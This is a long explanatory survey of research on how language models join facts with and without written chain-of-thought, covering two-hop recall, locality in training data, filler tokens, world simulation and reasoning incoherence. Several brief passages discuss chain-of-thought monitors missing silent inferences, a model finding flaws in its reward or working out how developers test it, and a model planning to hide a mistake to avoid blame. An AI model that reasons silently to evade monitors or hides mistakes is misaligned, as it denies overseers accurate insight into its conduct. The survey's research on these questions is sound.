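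In those failures, the lower layers had identified the bridge correctly. But when the network learns a fact in isolation, its lower layers can retrieve the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up a fact from a bridge. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the activations through the same layers a second time. The network then answered every kind of combined question, so written reasoning is not the only possible solution.

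These two explanations are compatible. Shi's models had learned their second facts during pretraining, presumably in many contexts, so they needed only a usable bridge. Zhang's network had a usable bridge but couldn't look up the second fact from it. Both problems may have affected the wholly invented trios, which would explain why models did so much worse on them than on the half-invented ones. This is a conjecture, because the studies used very different models and facts.

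### When training does the joining

A model can also join facts during training, before anyone asks a question. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with names like "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified City 50337, but about 5,000 of them together showed that it was Paris.

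Without examples in the prompt or any written reasoning, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to pick a typical food of the unnamed city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, giving the correct one an average probability of 57%. Other models learned simple functions from separate pairs of numbers and could then write out the functions' definitions and even invert them, despite having seen each pair in only one order. Treutlein and colleagues think the reversal curse did not apply because the models already knew how to invert simple functions.

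The joining probably took place during fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when researchers put up to 200 of the distance statements into its prompt, so it was unlikely to be recalling many statements and working out the answer when asked. Training could plausibly join these facts but not those about Russ and Showing because a network that represents City 50337 as Paris can predict thousands of distances from geography it has already learned, which reduces its training loss. Learning where Hay was born doesn't help it predict whom Russ married.

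The ability was unreliable. Models failed to learn some of the functions, and when they had to feed one learned function's output into another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both were tested on. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models of the time could make inferences of this kind that were complex enough to be dangerous. Still, a model can infer something during training without writing it down, so a monitor that reads its chain of thought may miss the inference.

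### What newer models have gained

Models have improved most at joining facts given in the prompt. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, and none reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which of them each of three other people shared a birth year with, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group.

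Much larger models answer such questions easily. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. The prompt contained the facts, with invented names, among 16 decoy chains. Every model correctly answered all the questions that joined two facts and at least 94% of those that joined three. Accuracy fell as the number of facts increased further, and Kimi, the best model, correctly answered 81% of questions with four facts and 29% with six.

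Detkov and colleagues also asked questions about real facts that the models had to recall, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They used a chain of facts only if the model correctly answered a separate question about each one, and they removed chains with obvious shortcuts. The models correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the questions that joined two facts, and at most 12% of those that joined four or more. Greenblatt's results for Gemini 3 Pro, described earlier, look similar, although he allowed filler after the question.

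Recent models can therefore often join two well-known facts silently, whereas the evidence from LLaMA-2 left some doubt that a model would use the bridge at all. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from size. Shi's much smaller models scored over 50% on their own facts, but the questions were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Longer chains from memory remain hard. One reason may be that the data a model needs to learn silent reasoning grows exponentially with the number of steps, as research cited by Pan and colleagues suggests.

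Models still connect newly learned facts poorly too. Qwen3, a 2025 model that Shi tested, scored 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, the same as the others. The best evidence on the reversal curse comes from older models, so it is uncertain how much the problem affects current ones. Larger training sets include more facts in both orders, which can hide the problem for famous people. But models still learn mainly by predicting the next token, so it probably persists for facts that appear in only one order.

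For oversight, whether a model recalls facts from memory or reads them in its prompt may matter more than the number of hops. Balesni and colleagues note that a model looking for flaws in its reward, or working out how its developers are testing it, might find most of the relevant facts in its context. Current models are best at joining facts without written reasoning when the facts are in context, so their failures on trivia recalled from memory may make them look more dependent on written reasoning than they would be when planning something harmful.

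## How written steps join separately learned facts

The models that learned about Russ, Hay and Showing could join those facts only by writing them out. Writing gives a model no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why it helps. Prystawski and colleagues offer the best-developed explanation, based on the locality of training data. A document is usually about a few closely related things, so a model often sees facts together when one bears directly on the other, and it learns those connections well. It rarely sees distant facts together, so it has little basis for answering a question that connects them. Written steps let it link them through connections it has learned.

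### A small world of probabilities

Prystawski and colleagues made this precise with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows between some of them. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on the variables whose arrows point to it. For example, rain makes a road wet, and a wet road makes a car take longer to stop. If there are no other arrows, someone who already knows that the road is wet can't predict the car's stopping time any better by learning that it rained.

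Call these variables A, B and C. The probability of C given A is then a sum over the possible values of B:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Anyone who knows the two links can therefore work out how A bears on C without having seen them together.

The model learns from samples that each list the values of only some variables. The observation distribution determines which variables appear together. It is local if each sample covers only variables that are close together in the net, such as rain with the road or the road with the car, but not rain with the car.

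After training, researchers can get the model's estimate of C given A in three ways. In direct prediction, the model gives a probability for C immediately. In scaffolded generation, the researchers name the intermediate variables in the best order, and the model writes a value for each before it gives a probability for C. In free generation, which is the closest to an ordinary chain of thought, the model also chooses which variables to write and continues until it reaches C. Because the model draws the intermediate values at random from its own probabilities, the researchers repeat the last two methods several times and average the results.

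### Why chaining beats guessing

Prystawski and colleagues proved a theorem for a simple case, in which the variables form a single chain and each training sample contains two neighbours. Let *p* be the distribution of the training samples, *u* the uniform distribution over all possible samples, and *q* the model's distribution. They assume that training finds the *q* that minimizes

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

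Here H is the cross-entropy, the average of −log *q* over samples from the other distribution. The first term rewards the model for predicting its training data. The second pulls it towards treating all possibilities as equally likely, which determines what it predicts where it has no data.

For two neighbouring variables, the best model gives a weighted average of the true probability and a uniform guess. For two variables that are not neighbours, the training data contain no examples, so the best model guesses uniformly. If the model instead links them by chaining its estimates for neighbours, the average result is again a weighted average of the true probability and a uniform guess. If the weight on the true probability is λ, the average chained estimate misses it by (1 − λ) times as much as the direct guess does. Since λ lies between 0 and 1, chaining has the smaller bias unless the true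 probability is itself uniform, in which case neither estimate is biased. The difference between the two biases is the reasoning gap.

Suppose the variables in the chain A → B → C are each 0 or 1, and B and C each copy the variable before them 90% of the time. Then P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9 and P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.1, and the same holds between B and C. If A is 1, C is 1 when both copies succeed or both fail, so the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

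Now suppose the model's estimate for each link is 80% truth and 20% uniform guess. Where the true link is 0.9, the model estimates 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and where the true link is 0.1, it estimates 0.18. Chaining these estimates gives 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.70. The true probability of C given A also happens to be 0.82 with these numbers, so chaining misses it by 0.12. The direct guess is 0.50, because the model has never seen A with C, and it misses by 0.32.

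The advantage shrinks as the chain gets longer. With five such links, the true probability is 0.66 and chaining gives 0.55, which is still better than 0.50 but closes only about a third of the gap between 0.50 and the true value.

The proof also requires that, for each value of the later variable, its probabilities given the different values of the earlier one add up to 1, as 0.9 and 0.1 do here. In the experiments, transformers guessed about pairs they hadn't seen using the overall frequency of the target rather than uniformly, as if a model that couldn't connect France's capital to a climate named the most common climate. If the proof assumes this behavior instead of uniform guessing, it no longer requires these sums to equal 1, but Prystawski and colleagues do not explain why transformers behave this way.

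This explanation differs from the one based on a network's fixed number of layers. The theorem covers the best possible distribution, whatever machine produces it, so a deeper network trained this way would have the same gap. But the theorem does not show that the intermediate step must be in text. A network that added up the possibilities for B in its activations would also arrive at 0.70. The training objective does not reward this, because no sample includes both A and C. Networks sometimes generalize in ways that their training did not directly reward, and the recent models that join two well-known facts without writing the intermediate step may have done so.

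The example also shows how written reasoning can substitute for a coherent world model. The model's two links imply a probability of 0.70, but it answers 0.50 when asked directly, so its judgements are inconsistent. Writing out the links produces a better answer but does not change the weights, so the model will answer 0.50 again the next time it is asked directly.

### The experiment

Prystawski and colleagues then tested whether real transformers show the gap in more complicated worlds. They built ten nets, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and 100 randomly placed arrows. They selected nets with strong connections between distant variables, because a model can come close to the right answer for weakly connected variables by always giving the target's overall frequency. In each net they picked 25 pairs of strongly related variables that were not neighbours, and never let both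 variables in a pair appear in the same training sample.

For each net, they trained a small GPT-2 with about 33 million parameters from scratch on a million samples. Each sample began with the name of a target variable, followed by lines such as "X42=1", the last of which gave the target's value. In the local condition, each sample contained a randomly chosen variable and those within some distance of it, except for about a fifth that the researchers dropped at random. In a second condition, the neighbourhoods came from a different net, so the variables in a sample often had little to do with each other. In a third, each sample contained nearly all the variables.

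| Variables in each sample | Squared error, pairs seen together | Free traces that separate the pair | Benefit of writing, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct neighbourhood | 0.003–0.004 | 70% | Substantial |
| Neighbourhood from another net | 0.052–0.056 | 34% | Little or none |
| Nearly all | 0.013 | 69% | Little or none |

The table's first results column shows the direct-prediction error for strongly related pairs of variables that appeared together in training. A trace separates a pair if the observed variable influences the target only through variables in the trace, as rain affects the car only through the wet road.

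On the held-out pairs, writing intermediate steps helped only when the model had trained on correct neighbourhoods. With that training, free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, even though 30% of its traces did not fully separate the pair. The model had learned to find useful steps without being told which ones to use, apparently because it had often seen related variables listed together. The steps had to be relevant. When the researchers made the model write values for unrelated variables, it did no better than when it predicted the answer directly. Some large models, by contrast, also benefit from meaningless tokens.

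With only one or two traces, free and scaffolded generation did worse than direct prediction, because a model that draws the wrong value for an intermediate variable then reasons from it. They did better than direct prediction once the researchers averaged more than three traces. An ordinary chain of thought is a single trace, which does little harm if each link is nearly certain, as with the capital of France, but could do a lot if the links are only probable. Prystawski and colleagues compare their averaging to self-consistency, a prompting method that takes the most common answer from several chains of thought.

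A model can also learn the long-range connections directly if its training data include them, but this takes more training. When every sample contained all the variables and the researchers held out no pairs, direct prediction needed about 650 million tokens to match what free generation achieved after about 200 million tokens of local data. Writing out steps can therefore make up for missing data, though a model trained on enough of the right data can do without it. The results were similar for networks with 4 to 87 million parameters, but this is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

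In *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) give a related account, which they tested on more realistic data, including graphs of facts joined by relations. They treat a new conclusion as a weighted sum over the indirect paths in the pretraining data that connect the facts. Training models on extra random paths through such graphs improved their multi-step reasoning. This fits the idea that models chain connections they already have, although a model may combine many paths at once rather than follow just one.

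### Where writing should not help

The locality account implies that writing out steps doesn't help when a model has often seen the relevant variables together. Results from the small networks support this. After training on correct neighbourhoods, their direct predictions for pairs they had seen together were typically off by only about 0.06, so reasoning had little error to reduce.

The account also implies that writing out steps cannot help when the local links are bad. Networks trained on neighbourhoods from the wrong net were typically off by about 0.23 even for pairs they had seen together. Their answers stayed close to the overall frequencies, so they had no reliable steps to chain.

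Large language models only partly fit the first of these predictions. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked two Gemini models and Qwen3-32B factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. Most questions required only one fact, so there was nothing to join, but reasoning still helped. On one set of questions, it nearly doubled the share that Qwen3 answered correctly at least once in many attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of single facts that models had stored, compared with 5–15% of those they had not. It also estimates that leading models can recall 10–20% of facts only by reasoning first.

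Some of this benefit comes from writing down related facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length. Across both sets of questions, such lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

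The locality account may be compatible with this. A small network that sees a pair of variables thousands of times learns the link almost perfectly, whereas a language model may have read an obscure fact only a few times. Text that names the tenth king of Nepal often names the other nine too, so writing those nine names recreates the context in which the model learned the tenth. Locality would then help even with recalling a single fact. But Gekhman and colleagues did not examine the training data, so this is a guess.

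Their results also cast some doubt on how much of the benefit comes from joining facts. They found no evidence that reasoning helped more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, though the complex questions were few and the estimates imprecise. A 2025 meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks, described by Pan and colleagues, found that chain-of-thought prompting brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. Locality may explain part of the gain in mathematics, since a model has often seen 3 × 7 but probably never 8,493 × 7, but the limit on how much a model can calculate in one forward pass explains it at least as well.

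Results from large models better fit the prediction that a false intermediate fact makes a wrong answer more likely. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote while reasoning. The final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases where all the facts were true and in 26.4% of cases where at least one was false. On the other set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. A gap remained when they compared different attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain it.

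### Written tokens as working memory

If written steps work by chaining, the network has to read earlier steps when it produces later ones. Researchers have seen this most clearly in very small networks. To decide whether a row of digits contains an odd number of 1s, a person can keep a running answer, which for 1, 0, 1, 1 goes odd, odd, even, odd. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to write out such answers and examined how they did it.

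To write the fourth running answer, the network needs the third answer, which is the token it wrote last, and the fourth digit. Attention in the first layer locates the marker at the end of the input, which lets the network work out how many answers it has written. Attention in the second layer uses that count to fetch the fourth digit, and a final calculation combines the digit with the previous answer. The written token holds the current state of the problem, so the network never has to recompute it from the start.

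Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. It attended to the same positions whatever the digits were. A network that had learned only to copy digits learned the odd-or-even task perfectly when the researchers retrained just its final calculation. This suggests a network can reuse one method of reading its own text for different problems. It is still a conjecture that large models use the same circuit.

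Changing the written steps gives more direct evidence that a network uses them. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply long numbers step by step. Without written steps, the model struggled with three-digit numbers and failed completely on longer ones, but with them it was almost always right. In one case, the researchers changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The model then wrote 59,471, the result that follows from the altered digit, instead of 59,451. The written digit thus worked like a variable in a computer program, storing a value for later steps to use.

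The model did not always use what it had written. While it was multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, the researchers changed a carried 0 to 9. The next digit changed, but the final product did not. The model had apparently learned to copy any number it multiplied by 1. Such shortcuts were the most common reason a change did not have its expected effect. Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on steps reduced to numbers and symbols, and it performed about as well, so the memory evidently did not have to be a readable explanation.

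### Parallel paths

Larger models can also read the same information from more than one place. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, gave Llama-2 7B problems about invented creatures so that it could not rely on memorized facts. For example, given that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, it had to decide whether Max is bright. It wrote that Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses, Max is therefore a tumpus, and so on to the answer.

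Researchers traced each written word back through the attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens a layer draws on. When the model copied a statement from the question, it mostly took the word from the question. When it drew an inference, such as that Max is a tumpus, some heads took the word from the steps it had already written. Other heads took the same word from the question or from the worked examples in the prompt, and several of them wrote it into the output at once. Words from the worked examples could be correct only by luck, because the creatures had different roles there. Fewer heads relied on those examples as the reasoning went on.

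So the text was one source among several, and a model that reads its written steps does not necessarily depend on them. Pan and colleagues describe similar evidence from language models that tracked a changing state. Particular neurons in the later layers corresponded to the possible states and updated with each written step, but the tracking still worked when the steps were noisy or incomplete.

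How much a model depends on the text seems to vary with task difficulty. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. The figure was 22.3% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In almost all the mathematics cases, the model silently carried on with the correct reasoning.

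Jia and Mu altered the three sets differently, changing numbers in the mathematics problems and inserting false claims elsewhere. But when they changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the continuations went wrong, so the kind of alteration does not explain the difference. A model might also fail a hard question on a second attempt without following the altered step. However, the continuations that went wrong reused more of the altered text than the others, which suggests that many of them did follow it. A small DeepSeek model with reasoning training was less easily misled, and its results differed less between easy and hard tasks.

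*Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that a few sentences in a reasoning model's chain of thought influence the later reasoning much more than the others do. It describes these results as preliminary, partly because a sentence's position in the text affects one of the measures.

### From probabilities to plans

Planning requires much more of a model than inference in the Bayes nets did. Each sample named its target at the top, and the model only had to connect it to a variable whose value it already had. Someone planning a project has to choose among many possible actions, often without knowing which intermediate results will matter. They also use abstract steps, such as deciding to travel by train before considering any particular train. Prystawski and colleagues leave abstraction to future work and warn that it makes choosing useful steps much harder.

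A planner also needs to know what its actions will cause, not just which things tend to occur together. A wet road is evidence of rain, but hosing down the road does not make it rain. The small networks learned only from observations and were tested only on what one observation implied about another, so good performance on those tests does not show that a model could use written steps to predict the results of its actions.

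Long plans also require many links, and in the worked example, a chain of five imperfect links lost most of a real connection. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study of planning in Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only when the examples in the prompt closely resembled the test problems, and the benefit quickly faded as the problems became more complex than the examples. Reasoning models may do much better because, unlike the models in that study and the small networks, they have been trained to choose and check their steps. Their success would not confirm the locality account, though, because the training could have taught them to plan in other ways.

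If the account does extend to planning, a model should need written steps more for unfamiliar plans than for familiar ones. Without them, it should have difficulty forming a plan that combines ideas from fields people rarely write about together. It might need no written steps for a plan that people have described many times, such as hiding a mistake to avoid blame, because the ideas involved often appear together in its training data.

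## Whether the written reasoning is itself coherent

A chain of thought can be free of contradictions and still conflict with another that the same model writes. People use "coherence" to mean either consistency within one chain of thought or consistency across all of a model's chains of thought, whatever prompts produced them. A coherent world model requires consistency across them, meaning that everything in them could be true of one world.

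Suppose a city's emergency services use a language model to plan routes. A dispatcher asks how an ambulance should get from the hospital to the stadium. The model writes that the stadium is across the river and that Mill Bridge is the nearest crossing and is open, so the ambulance should take it. A minute later, another dispatcher starts a new conversation and asks how a fire engine should get from the depot beside the hospital to the school beside the stadium. The model writes that the school is across the river and that Mill Bridge is closed for repairs, so the engine should use the tunnel. Each plan follows from its premises, but the two traces contradict each other about whether the bridge is open, and someone who read only one of them would not notice.

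Within a trace, the model can read what it has already written, which helps keep its reasoning consistent. A new conversation starts without that text, so the model may begin from a different premise. Writing out its reasoning can therefore keep the model consistent on one problem without giving it a coherent world model.

Written reasoning could still make a model's answers agree more often. If the model reliably recalls the true state of the bridge whenever it names the bridge, both traces will contain the same premise. Such recall depends on how well the model has learned each fact, and the false statements that Gekhman's group found in Gemini's reasoning show that recall is far from perfect.

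### Simulating a world in text

A model can keep a plan more consistent by writing down the state of the world as well as its actions. Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, blamed many failed plans on chains of thought that left the states out. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, a model would write that it picked up the red block and put it on the blue one, but not what the stacks looked like afterwards. A few moves later, it might try to pick up a block that had another on top of it.

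Hao and colleagues proposed a remedy called Reasoning via Planning (RAP) in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). RAP uses one language model in two roles. The model first proposes an action, such as picking up the orange block, then reads the current arrangement and the action and describes the new arrangement in writing. The trace therefore alternates between states and actions, and each new action starts from a written state.

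Because the model can predict where an action leads, RAP can also compare several possible futures before choosing a plan. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches more often but still tries neglected ones. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), RAP scores each step by combining the probability the model gives the action with how much progress the action makes towards the goal. The survey reports strong results on Blocksworld and logical reasoning. But the search relies on the model's own predictions, so if the model writes a wrong state, the search will plan from that wrong state.

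By 2026 developers were training models specifically to simulate environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two models trained on more than 10 million records of software agents working in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and Android phones. Each model is given the interaction so far and the agent's next action, writes a chain of thought, and then predicts what the environment will return.

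In one case, the agent requested a page from a web server on its own machine and passed the result to a program that formats data. The simulator reasoned that the software needed to run the server was missing, so the server had never started and nothing was listening for the request. It predicted that the request would fail silently and that the formatting program would receive empty input and report a particular error. A model could easily have represented each of these facts separately and still predicted a normal web page.

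The Qwen team counted 1,347 places in 129 of these chains of thought where the model interrupted itself with "Wait!" to check a prediction, about ten per chain. In another example, the model simulated nine successive requests to a Notion workspace and kept the user's identifier and the links between records consistent throughout. The 129 chains came from curated demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how often the model reasons this well, and the count doesn't show how many interruptions led to a valid correction. On the team's benchmark, which grades predictions against what the real environment returned, the larger model averaged 58.7 and the best competitor, GPT-5.4, averaged 58.3. Both scored lowest on web search, below 38.

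The same model can simulate worlds that contradict each other. The Qwen team had it generate fictional worlds to train search agents. Given the premise that 430 people had moved to Mars by 2030, it produced matching population records, news articles and search results. It would presumably do the same for a world in which nobody had left Earth. The consistency comes from the description in the prompt and the text that accumulates after it. The team found that the simulations became less accurate when the initial description lacked detail.

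Training on simulation also made the model a better agent. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model predicted that the server chose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, and it spent the rest of its time adjusting the routes. After the training, it predicted that the check came first, added the addresses to the list of known recipients and solved the problem. Both plans made sense given the model's prediction, but only the second prediction was correct. Over many such tasks, the share of written predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. More than a fifth were still wrong, and reasoning based on a wrong prediction can read as smoothly as any other.

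### Keeping a world running

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *World Agent*. They gave eight models a story in instalments and asked them to make its events happen in a simulated world. The models acted through software tools, and a separate program stored the world's state and answered their queries about it, so they didn't have to remember everything themselves.

In one scene, a courier carries a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. The story may not mention that the courier hands the card to the guard, but the model has to make that happen. If the courier arrives and the gate opens without a handover, every event in the story has taken place, but the card played no part in opening the gate. Chen and colleagues therefore scored the events separately from the relations between them, such as whether one event caused another or came before it.

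At the easiest level, the models received a world that already had its objects and rules. At the middle level, they had to write the rules, and at the hardest they started with only a map. Scores fell as the researchers removed this structure. The best model, Qwen-3.8-Max, completed 94% of the requirements in the first instalment at the easiest level and 77% in the last at the hardest. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash fell from 91% to 59%. The average share of causal relations that the models got right dropped from 68% to 36%, and at the hardest level every model scored lowest on these. At the middle level, seven of the eight models had even more trouble constructing the rules than getting causal relations right.

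In a second set of tests, the models had to predict how a world would change by itself. Chen and colleagues scored the predictions from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed and false changes. When the prompt stated the rules in full, five models scored between 0.56 and 0.72. When it described them only in general terms, all eight scored between 0.03 and 0.15. The models were better at predicting which rules would take effect than what values they would produce, partly because nobody could guess an exact quantity that the description left out. Still, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the models simulated a world much better when the text specified it than when they had to fill in the details themselves.

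Feedback improved the models' scores. Without the full rules or any feedback, the average score fell from 0.27 to 0.04 over the course of a run. When the models learned what had happened after each step, the average stayed near 0.4. Even with this feedback, no model scored above 0.25 when predicting the state of the world 48 time units ahead.

Half of the eight were "Flash" models, which developers generally build for speed, and the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Five of the eight also ran only nine cases, which the researchers had chosen for how well they separated the other three models. A leading model could score quite differently. The causal errors are harder to dismiss, because forgetting can't easily explain them when a program is keeping track of the state.

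### Tokens that carry no meaning

Greenblatt found that meaningless filler text improved the performance of the most capable models he tested, which is unexpected if written steps help by stating facts that later steps use. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports the same for two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, when the filler came between the question and the answer. On a two-step task about the positions of letters, a row of dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%. On a task that required adding two recalled numbers, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%, while counting raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%.

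The filler had no effect when it came before the question. This makes sense because in a transformer, each token's activations depend only on that token and those before it, so the network can't use a dot's position to work on a question that comes later. A dot after the question does give the network another position at which to compute, but unlike the word "Paris", it can't record what the network has worked out.

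Networks also don't learn to use filler easily. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) trained small transformers on a mixture of filler and steps tailored to each problem. On the longer problems, the transformers did no better with filler than the baseline. One network exceeded 95% accuracy on shorter problems, but it still reached 93% with only a tenth of the filler, so it probably made little use of the filler.

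A greater challenge to the claim comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find routes through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The training examples included the steps of a standard search algorithm called A\*. At each step, A\* explores the cell with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

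where g(n) is the distance from the start to cell n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance from there to the goal. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program can check whether every step that a network writes is valid.

A network trained only on mazes and their routes solved 10% of new mazes. Adding correct A\* traces to the training data raised this to 80%. The researchers then shuffled the traces so that each maze came with a trace from a different maze. A network trained on this shuffled data solved 83%, although the trace it wrote before each answer was never valid for the maze it was solving.

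The table shows these results for mazes without loops and for a more open kind with loops, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. All the networks trained on 500,000 examples before that stage. The last column counts valid traces only among mazes the network solved.

| Mazes | Traces in training | Solved, before → after | Valid traces, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 80% → 90% | 98% → 98% |
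| Without loops | From another maze | 83% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56% → 89% | 81% → 43% |
| With loops | From another maze | 89% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

These networks must have computed the route in their activations, either while they generated the irrelevant trace or as they generated the moves. So a trace can improve a plan without containing anything about it. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the traces follow a consistent form, not whether they are correct. Similarly, Pan and colleagues describe how models can reach correct answers when prompted with examples of invalid reasoning, as long as the examples keep a coherent structure.

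For mazes with loops, reinforcement learning made the network much better at finding routes, but the share of valid traces nearly halved. The test is strict, since one illegal step invalidates a trace that may run to thousands of tokens, but the decline is still clear. This result is also a warning about reasoning models, because training them for better answers does not guarantee that their reasoning will stay consistent.

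It is less certain whether ordinary language models use their reasoning in this way. The maze networks were trained on half a million examples of one kind of problem, and training on shuffled traces didn't reward them for relying on what they had written. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned a general model, Qwen3 8B, on the mazes, but that model was also trained intensively on one task. In the earlier multiplication experiment, however, changing a carried digit in the model's text usually changed its answer. The results with meaningless tokens therefore show that content isn't always what makes writing useful, but not that models can do without it on unfamiliar problems.

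### Scattered errors in long reasoning

If text keeps a model on a consistent path, more of it might be expected to make the model's answers more stable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that when models reasoned for longer, their errors were more erratic. They gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

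error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are erratic.

For programming tasks, they checked which of a set of tests the model's code passed. Suppose a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the code passes one particular test with probability *p*. The average result is *p*, so the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, and the share due to variance is

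p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A model that passes 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, while one that always fails has an incoherence of 0. A high incoherence score means that a model's remaining errors are unpredictable, not that the model is worse.

Incoherence was higher on questions that made the models reason for longer, but those questions were also harder. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual had substantially higher incoherence than shorter ones but about the same accuracy. The same was true of programming attempts that took more actions.

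This doesn't show that writing more causes the scatter. A model may write more because it has started badly or because its first two attempts at the problem disagree. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget helps models notice and correct mistakes. Averaging the answers from *E* attempts also helped, as averaging did for the small networks in the Bayes-net experiment. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while the bias stayed the same.

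"Incoherence" here means variance in a model's answers to the same question, which has little to do with whether its judgements fit one world. A model that always gave the same answer to each question would have no variance, even if its answers to different questions contradicted each other. The study is still relevant because it shows that a model can reason to different conclusions from the same weights and the same prompt. That should happen less often if the written reasoning were based on a stable internal picture. The dispatcher in the earlier example might get a different answer about the bridge just by asking the same question again.

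Hägele and colleagues see their results as a reason to expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with known correct answers, which they needed to measure bias. They note that finding hidden goals is a different problem.

### The dispute over puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down on long plans even when they have plenty of room to write. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles they could make steadily larger. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

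Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models on puzzles of different sizes. Ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on large ones. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles grew, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

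Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that the tests were at fault. One puzzle asks the player to ferry pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. The criticism is decisive for those unsolvable versions, and a follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), accepts it.

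Lawsen's objection to the Hanoi results is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 or more disks would not fit within 64,000 tokens. But most models failed before nine disks, and the 255 moves needed for eight take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, since some wrote that they would cut the list short. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes other failures beyond about eight disks, where models broke the rules or returned to earlier positions.

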